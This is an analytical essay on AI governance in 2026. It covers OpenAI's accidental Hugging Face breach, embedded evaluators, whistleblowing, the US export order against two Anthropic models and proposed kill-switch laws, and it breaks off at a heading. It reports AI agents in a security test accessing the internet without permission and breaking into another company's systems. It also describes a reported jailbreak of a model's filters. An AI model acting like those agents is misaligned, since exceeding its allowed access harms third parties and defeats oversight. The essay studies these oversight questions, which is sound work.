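In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) reports that its security team noticed unusual activity, but that Hugging Face's staff had already detected and stopped the intrusion on their side by the time the two companies spoke. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already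 revoked them because of the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool at OpenAI had raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. About a month before that alert, an internal team had seen agents accessing the internet without permission.

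The staff on call had the authority to stop the test, though they would have lost some research by doing so. They also had the best available evidence and enough time, since the break-in was still two weeks away, but they missed the threat. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios reports that OpenAI has since claimed its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but an alert would have helped only if the staff had acted on it, and they did not act in June.

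OpenAI investigated the incident itself, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse how the agents had behaved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to limit their 91-page analysis to events from 7 to 13 July. The decision of 27 June fell outside that period, and the public knows about it because OpenAI disclosed it in its own report.

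Outside authorities became involved only after the damage. In August the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general of other states asked it to preserve documents. Unlike METR and Redwood, attorneys general can demand answers under threat of a penalty.

Australia's government learned only after a delay about an AI incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Until it knew, it couldn't check whether patients' records were safe, warn the patients or hold the company responsible to account. A late report may still lead to a penalty, but the people affected have lost time in which they could have protected themselves. A fixed deadline for notifying the governments concerned would mean that whoever has the most to lose from reporting no longer chooses when to do it.

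### What embedded evaluators can change

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every company at the frontier give a team of independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

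Companies already publish long reports on the risks of their models. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator who can read internal documents and talk to staff may notice what the company has left out.

The terms of access took some negotiation. People quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work.

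CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architectures. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what was removed. Newer evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

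An earlier METR project at Anthropic, separate from the embedded team, shows some of what such access can achieve. Anthropic's public risk report of August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. METR was able to read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The public wording was defensible, but "about twofold" would have been more informative.

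Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. An outsider with access only to the public report would have struggled to reach that judgement.

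Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, again with a lot of uncertainty. The measure covers well-defined tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work.

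Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but a company could use the same argument to hide evidence that embarrassed it. METR has the right to say that something is missing, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

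The evaluators also cannot stop anything. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank supervisor works for an agency that can fine the bank or restrict its business. If METR concluded that a training run was dangerous, it could tell Anthropic's managers and later the public, but the managers would decide what to do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that Anthropic had probably crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy. Her opinion puts pressure on Anthropic, but Anthropic decides how to interpret its own policy.

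Six people also cannot look at everything. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. The companies also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Embedded evaluators are therefore most useful for the second of the five questions, whether anyone else could examine the evidence. They help little with the fourth, who could overrule the decision, unless their findings go to someone with the power to overrule it.

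### Employees who warn, resign or disclose

Employees know a great deal about their company's systems but have almost no formal power over them. In July, some warned together by signing "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for an international capacity to pace AI development. The signatories came from several competing companies, which makes the letter harder to dismiss as one company's attempt to hold back another. Amodei linked to the letter in September and used its phrase, but his first step was one that companies could take by themselves.

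A resignation can make a warning more persuasive because the person gives something up. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits his departure with helping to make worries about safety mainstream. Giving up money is good evidence that someone is sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right. Someone who resigns also loses access to internal evidence, so their knowledge of the company's systems soon goes out of date.

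Some companies have made it expensive for employees to speak publicly about them after leaving. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. The press coverage brought this about without a regulator stepping in, but only because Kokotajlo was willing to lose the shares.

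Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. These employees need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they don't have to be right. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

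The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another department has to rely on more general laws. It does not cover disclosure to journalists. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, can protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger to the public is imminent.

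These rules would have mattered to the contact who sent test logs to the laboratory director. California's law would not protect her for giving confidential documents to a rival company, but it would protect her if she worked on safety and sent the same logs to the attorney general. The law therefore steers evidence towards a body with some authority and no product to sell, although an attorney general's office may not have anyone who can interpret the logs before six o'clock.

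### Civil disobedience and violence

Private citizens usually lack both the evidence and the legal power to act. New Humanist observed in late 2025 that fear of AI had produced very little protest compared with fear of nuclear war or climate change. Members of the group Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and accepted arrest. There has also been violence. In April 2026, San Francisco police arrested a man accused of trying to set fire to the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the Associated Press. Nobody was hurt.

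The philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. People who practise it usually accept the legal penalty to show that they respect the legal system as a whole. A protester who sits in a company's doorway forces others to pay attention but leaves the decision about AI to them. The police can quickly remove her, and a court can hear her reasons. Someone who discloses documents also leaves the decision to others, giving them evidence they can check. After leaking the Pentagon Papers, Daniel Ellsberg surrendered to the authorities and stood trial. Oren Gross later argued that officials who break the law in an emergency should do much the same.

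Someone who attacks a developer takes the decision away from everyone else. The victim cannot answer the accusation, and no court can reverse a death. The unilateralist's curse is also at its worst here, because almost anyone can commit violence. Suppose a million people believe that AI threatens humanity, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of wrongly concluding that an attack is justified. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

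1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 = 0.99995

A movement that accepted violence in principle would therefore be almost certain to produce an unjustified attack, however thoughtful most of its members were.

Critics may object that an act should be judged morally by how much harm it does and prevents, rather than by this distinction. A leak that taught criminals to defeat a model's safeguards might hurt more people than smashing a server would. Most people also accept that a bystander may use force to save others from a killer. If a company were about to cause everyone's death and no government would intervene, it seems strange that its neighbours could justifiably do no more than hold a sit-in.

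The critics are right about leaks. Ellsberg kept back some volumes of the Pentagon Papers that concerned diplomatic negotiations, and anyone who discloses documents about AI has a similar duty to consider what they would enable. But the comparison with a killer fails even if the attacker's beliefs about AI are true. Defensive force has to be necessary and have a good chance of preventing the harm. Hurting an executive or an engineer would certainly be a serious wrong, and it would barely reduce the danger. Colleagues would take over the work, copies of the models would remain, and competitors would continue. The attack would probably also make governments treat everyone who warns about AI as a security risk, and make companies more secretive.

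This answer draws a less sharp line around damage to property. New Humanist recalls that Plowshares activists in the 1980s damaged military equipment, including nuclear warheads. They typically waited to be arrested, so they resembled civil disobedients more than saboteurs who flee. With AI, however, a person outside a data centre cannot tell which machines are training a model and which are helping to dispatch ambulances. If she damaged them, she would be risking other people's lives on a guess, even if she then waited to be arrested.

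### How far to trust a company's judgement

That leaves most of the decisions with the companies, at least while no law gives them to anyone else. Company staff understand the models better than outsiders do, and can stop a training run within minutes of an alert. OpenAI slowed Astra's development before it had proof that the model was dangerous. Few agencies could have acted so early, because they would have had to learn about the model first.

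But the companies have a great deal of money at stake. When Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic had already confidentially filed draft documents for a possible public share sale, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. METR found that during the same months the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Amodei may well be sincere, because he proposed to slow the whole industry, not only his own company, though his position gives him a strong incentive to believe that careful companies should keep building.

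In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei does not explain how the company would discover this. Amodei accepts part of this point in his essay, where he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and asks for legislation.

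A company that stops its own product usually loses money, so its claim to have found a danger deserves to be taken seriously. However, a dramatic warning can advertise how powerful a model is, and some readers took Amodei's September essay as marketing before the share sale. A company that restarts a paused run, or judges that its safeguards are sufficient, has a financial interest in that conclusion. Outsiders therefore have much more reason to check OpenAI's decision to resume training on 28 August than its decision to slow down on 7 August.

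This suggests letting a company stop its own systems at once but requiring somebody else's agreement before it restarts them. But managers would hesitate to stop a system if they might lose control of the restart. The staff who saw the alert on 27 June did not stop the test, even though they could have restarted it whenever they liked. A milder rule might work better. The company could stop its systems freely, but before restarting them it would have to show its evidence to an outside body and give that body a few days to object.

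The members of that body would need a mandate that the companies lack. Nobody elected the managers of OpenAI or Anthropic, and most of the people who would suffer from a missed threat are neither customers nor shareholders of those companies. A company is entitled to withdraw its own product, but that doesn't entitle it to decide how much risk everyone else should bear when it releases the product again.

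## Case report: the US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government issued an order against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which took the decision about them away from the company. The order lasted 18 days. The government and Anthropic have since publicly explained their actions, but they disagree about how dangerous Fable was, and lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal.

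### From the executive order to the restoration

On 2 June the Trump administration issued an executive order on advanced AI. According to S&P Global (2026), it told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release. Officials and the developer would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. A critic quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* said the order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead" because it bound nobody.

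Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with filters, to the public on 9 June. Ghaffary and Eastland explain in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that when a user asked about subjects such as cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic passed the question to a different model, Opus 4.8. Anyone who found a way round the filters (a jailbreak) might therefore reach some of the abilities that Anthropic had kept from the public.

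The letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, little more than three days after Fable became public.

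Anthropic's staff met officials online, and its engineers went to the Commerce Department on 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder, reportedly took over the negotiations from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, but Fable stayed off. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

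A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the company agreed in return to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) adds that neither side described the technical changes that had satisfied officials.

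### What each side said about the danger

Lutnick's first letter gave no reasons beyond citing laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use. The fullest early account of the government's case came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He also said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when it refused.

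In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered questions from a House committee. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. He said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such assessments. In S&P Global's account, he did not say what any assessment of Fable found.

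Anthropic gave a different account on the night of the order. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company had watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's abilities at once.

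This account comes from a company that was losing revenue every hour while it prepared to sell shares to the public. The account also doesn't mention Sacks's most damaging claim, that officials had asked for a fix and Anthropic had refused. But Sacks was defending an administration he had worked for, and his account is no easier to check.

The two descriptions of the jailbreak could both be accurate. Someone demonstrating the technique might find only trivial flaws, while a skilled attacker using it on a hospital's network might find much worse ones. The benefit of stopping Fable alone depended on how much more the jailbreak let people do with it than they could already do with other models. If they could do nothing more, the order gained very little by stopping it.

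*Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (News Anyway, 2026), a weak source, repeats a report that the head of the British institute's attack team spoke of "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak four days before the order. If the report is accurate, it does not contradict Anthropic, because the team could have made progress without achieving a universal jailbreak. But it would make the government's worry more reasonable than Anthropic's description of the demonstration suggests.

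### Is using a model an export?

Export law let the government act within a day, but it was not written for this purpose. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technical information that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which Kessler runs, applies the detailed rules.

The bureau normally restricts a new kind of item by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. To avoid the delay, it can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells that company it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular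 buyers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a regulation that allows is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gives this concern some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for citizens of all other foreign countries. The government could argue that the broader requirement stops a Chinese intelligence officer from opening an account under a Canadian name, but he could still use an American name, because the order's terms left Americans free to use both models.

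The letter's other ground is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had carried out the consultation that the section requires. Kessler later told Congress that no other department had reviewed the order and that is-informed letters do not need such a review. That may be true of ordinary letters, but it does not obviously exempt this order from a requirement in a different law.

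Even with valid grounds, the government can license only exports of something the act covers. Suppose a Canadian programmer in Toronto asks Fable a question and reads the answer, while the model runs on a computer in Virginia. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, never leave Virginia, and the programmer doesn't see them or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, which the bureau has treated as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out.

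Suppose the programmer moves to an office in California. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule would plausibly apply if she worked for Anthropic and could copy the weights, but if she only reads Fable's answers, it is hard to see what technology anyone has released to her. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

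The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese developers do this to its models, so the company would find it awkward to dismiss the argument. In response, Harvard Law Review compares distillation to recovering a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Experts can sometimes do this, yet the rules do not treat sharing the runnable version as a deemed export of the source code. The comparison is good, but it would be weaker if distillation turned out to be much easier than recovering source code.

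Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answer might itself be controlled if it helped someone build a cyber weapon, because the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This would fit the government's fear better than any theory about the model as a whole. But the letter named the two models rather than dangerous answers, and it did not identify which controlled items the models could help anyone make.

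Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown also mention the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote use. They read it as a sign that Congress thinks the bureau currently lacks this power. The bill does not prove this, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

The government's legal position was strongest on Anthropic's foreign employees and weakest on ordinary users abroad. Addressing the danger required almost the reverse, because anyone with an account can use a jailbreak, while the employees included some of the people best able to fix it.

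### A lawsuit without a ruling

The first legal challenge to the order came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers and had been building its product on Fable. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June, the company asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside.

Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a small company that loses the best tool for a few weeks may never catch up with its competitors. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's argument that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and that no existing export classification covers a model that people use over the internet. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the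 government from doing the same to OpenAI or any other developer.

The court never ruled on Legion's suit. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion had dropped its claims by 7 July, according to Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. American courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and always ends too soon for a judgment, but someone has to keep pursuing the case. Legion had its model back and little reason to keep paying lawyers. Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a ruling, was not a party. It was negotiating with the department at the time and said it was grateful for the administration's partnership.

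The law is therefore as uncertain as it was on 12 June. The bureau could send the same letter to another company, and a stop of two or three weeks might again end before any judge ruled on it.

### Was it retaliation?

Anthropic was already in court with another part of the government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth excluded the company from the department's supply chain as a security risk. He relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California set aside the exclusion under the narrower statute. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September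 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the broader statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority attributed the exclusion to the contract dispute and found no causal link with the company's public statements about safety. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

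Neither ruling was about the export order, but the quarrel made people suspicious of it. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other similarly capable models. But Lutnick issued the order, not Hegseth, and the warning apparently came from a large investor in Anthropic, which had no obvious wish to hurt the company. That month the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Dislike of Anthropic may have made officials less patient with it, but the public evidence does not show that they invented the danger.

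### The order against the five questions

The order's defenders say that a government must be able to act quickly on evidence it cannot publish. Most critics do not dispute this, but object that the order had no stated standard or published reasons, and that nobody outside the Commerce Department had to approve it first. Other critics are more annoyed with Anthropic, which had asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models and then complained when it blocked two of Anthropic's models.

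The government had a much stronger mandate than the companies that had been making such decisions alone, because Lutnick served an elected president and cited a statute. But Congress wrote that statute to stop sensitive technology from leaving the country, and it is doubtful that it covers people who type questions into a website. The order's defenders have a good argument that some official should be able to stop a dangerous model within a day, but that argument does not show that Congress had already given Lutnick that power.

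The government has a fair reason to keep the evidence secret, because publishing a jailbreak would help others use it. But it could have disclosed its standard for suspending a model without revealing the technique. For example, officials could have said that they would suspend any model whose safeguards an amateur could defeat to attack a power grid. The reason for secrecy also doesn't apply to people the government already trusts with secrets. The four House members offered to hold a classified meeting. They asked whether other public models had the same abilities, whether the department had tested them all against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Anthropic claims it received nothing in writing. If that is true, written details could have helped it fix the flaw sooner.

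How much time officials had is harder to say. If a serious jailbreak had been spreading among criminals, waiting even a weekend for a committee might have been reckless. But according to Sacks, officials had already asked Anthropic to act and received an answer, so there was time for at least one exchange. Urgency also cannot explain the whole 18 days, because the government could have stopped the models on Friday night and shown its evidence to a judge or an independent panel the next week. An order that lasts until further notice lets the official who issued it decide when any review happens.

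Hardly anyone could overrule Lutnick. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but it had to apply to his own department. Other departments had no vote, Congress could only ask questions, and the one lawsuit ended without a hearing on the main issues. The president could presumably have reversed the order, so there was some check within the executive branch.

Kessler later answered for the decision before a committee that has some influence over the bureau, which wanted its enforcement budget raised from $122 million to $301 million. Members of both parties complained about how the bureau makes policy. The senior Democrat on the committee said private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. When Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more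 regulation "equates to more national security". Nobody was penalised at the hearing, but the possibility of losing money may make the bureau more careful.

Foreigners had even less say. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, so for a time one of the few outside bodies able to judge whether they were dangerous could not examine them. Several allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a country that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". According to Just Security, a White House memorandum had insisted the week before that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend, yet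 the order made a company do much the same to America's allies.

The order also changed what the voluntary framework of 2 June means in practice. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. A developer may therefore share its next model because it fears a similar order. That pressure could help catch real dangers earlier, but it gives officials influence over every release without a rule that anyone can read or appeal against. Sam Altman complained that he did not like "the government picking the customers". Several bills would replace this improvised power with one defined by Congress.

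### Did Anthropic get what it asked for?

On 10 June, two days before the letter, Amodei published an essay that called for qualified outsiders to test frontier models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The tests would be compulsory, and he wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model if they found unacceptable risks. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, thought the company had brought the order on itself with its warnings, and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls but still called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI.

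A harsher version of this criticism is that Anthropic wanted the power to exist and objected only to who held it. Amodei's essay counts against this, because it asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" before the order was issued. His scheme would also do better than the order on some of the five questions. Its mandate would come from a law written for the purpose, and someone other than the government and the company would have examined the evidence.

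His scheme works less well when a decision is urgent. Outsiders may need weeks to assess a model, which is tolerable before a release but not when someone finds a jailbreak three days after it. A workable law would also need to allow a short emergency stop, and a company subject to one would probably still say that the evidence was weak.

Anthropic objected to more than the procedure. It argued that every developer's safeguards have flaws like the narrow jailbreak behind the recall, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt the whole industry's releases. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, likewise argues that regulators cannot demand perfection because nobody can make a useful model impossible to misuse. This is convincing, but if a model is dangerous enough, finding the same flaw in all its competitors is a reason to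 worry about them too. We don't know whether Anthropic would accept a halt from a fair and lawful body that drew this conclusion, because no such body has ever ordered one.

### Whether there was a threat at all

The government let the models return after less than three weeks and no disaster followed, but this is little evidence that the order was a false alarm. Whether the alarm was false or Anthropic had fixed a real danger, we would expect officials to stop the model, the company to play down the flaw, the two sides to negotiate, and access to return with some new promises. Someone who thought on 12 June that there was a 30 per cent chance of a serious threat has little reason to change that estimate because of the letter of 30 June.

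Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. This could mean that engineers fixed a dangerous flaw, or that officials looked more closely and found that the flaw had never been serious. Each side had a reason to leave this vague. The government would not want to admit a mistake, and Anthropic would not want to admit that it had released an unsafe product shortly before a share sale.

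The harm the order caused is almost as uncertain. Legion described its losses in a complaint, but no court tested its claims. Nobody has counted the software flaws that banks, hospitals and allied governments would have found with Mythos in those 18 days, or checked whether attackers found any of them first.

Independent testers could still settle part of the question. They would need the original demonstration and the version of Fable that was public on 12 June, with the same filters. They could then try the jailbreak on difficult targets and compare the results with those of GPT-5.5 without a jailbreak. If Fable did no better, Anthropic was right that the order removed almost no danger. If Fable did much better, officials had good reason to want it offline that night, though they may have lacked the legal power to order its removal.

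## Laws and bills: who would be given the power to stop an AI system

Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's view that the June order showed enormous power with no coherent legal framework for using it. Members of Congress, the state of California and Anthropic have since proposed frameworks, but none had become law by early December. The European Union has a law in force, but it suits slow investigations better than emergencies.

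### One law and three proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to suspend or shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could order a suspension or shutdown. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

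California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that included a kill switch. In September 2026 he told state agencies to reconsider the idea, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited two reasons: people had apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents had worked to defeat companies' security. Under the recommendations the agencies released in November, the state would set safety standards, require independent testing, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

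Anthropic has been lobbying for a federal bill based on proposals it published in June. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which relies on reporting by Politico, an independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each laboratory and its models. If the evaluator found a risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department would then have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the model's release.

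The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Article 93 of the Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | Bill backed by Anthropic | EU AI Act |
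|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, early December 2026 | In a House committee | Not binding; the legislature would have to act | Anthropic is lobbying for it | In force |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred, such as interference with a shutdown instruction, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control | A risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of $1 billion in damage | The Commission considers a restriction necessary and appropriate |
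| Decider | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | Federal judge, on evidence from the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Who else must be involved | Commerce Secretary and Director of National Intelligence, consulted first | The developer, which gets the first chance to act | An independent evaluator, which reports the risk | The developer, which the Commission must normally hear first |
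| Review | After the order | After the order, though a court may suspend it | Before the order | By a court, after the decision |
| Duration | No limit | Until the imminent danger passes | Not reported | No fixed limit |
| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | For the legislature to set | Contempt of court | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European and American penalties can be similar in size. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion in Europe, and defying an American order for 60 days would cost it the same amount. For a company that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold, defying an American order for a single day could cost more than the entire European fine.

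### What would count as a reason to stop

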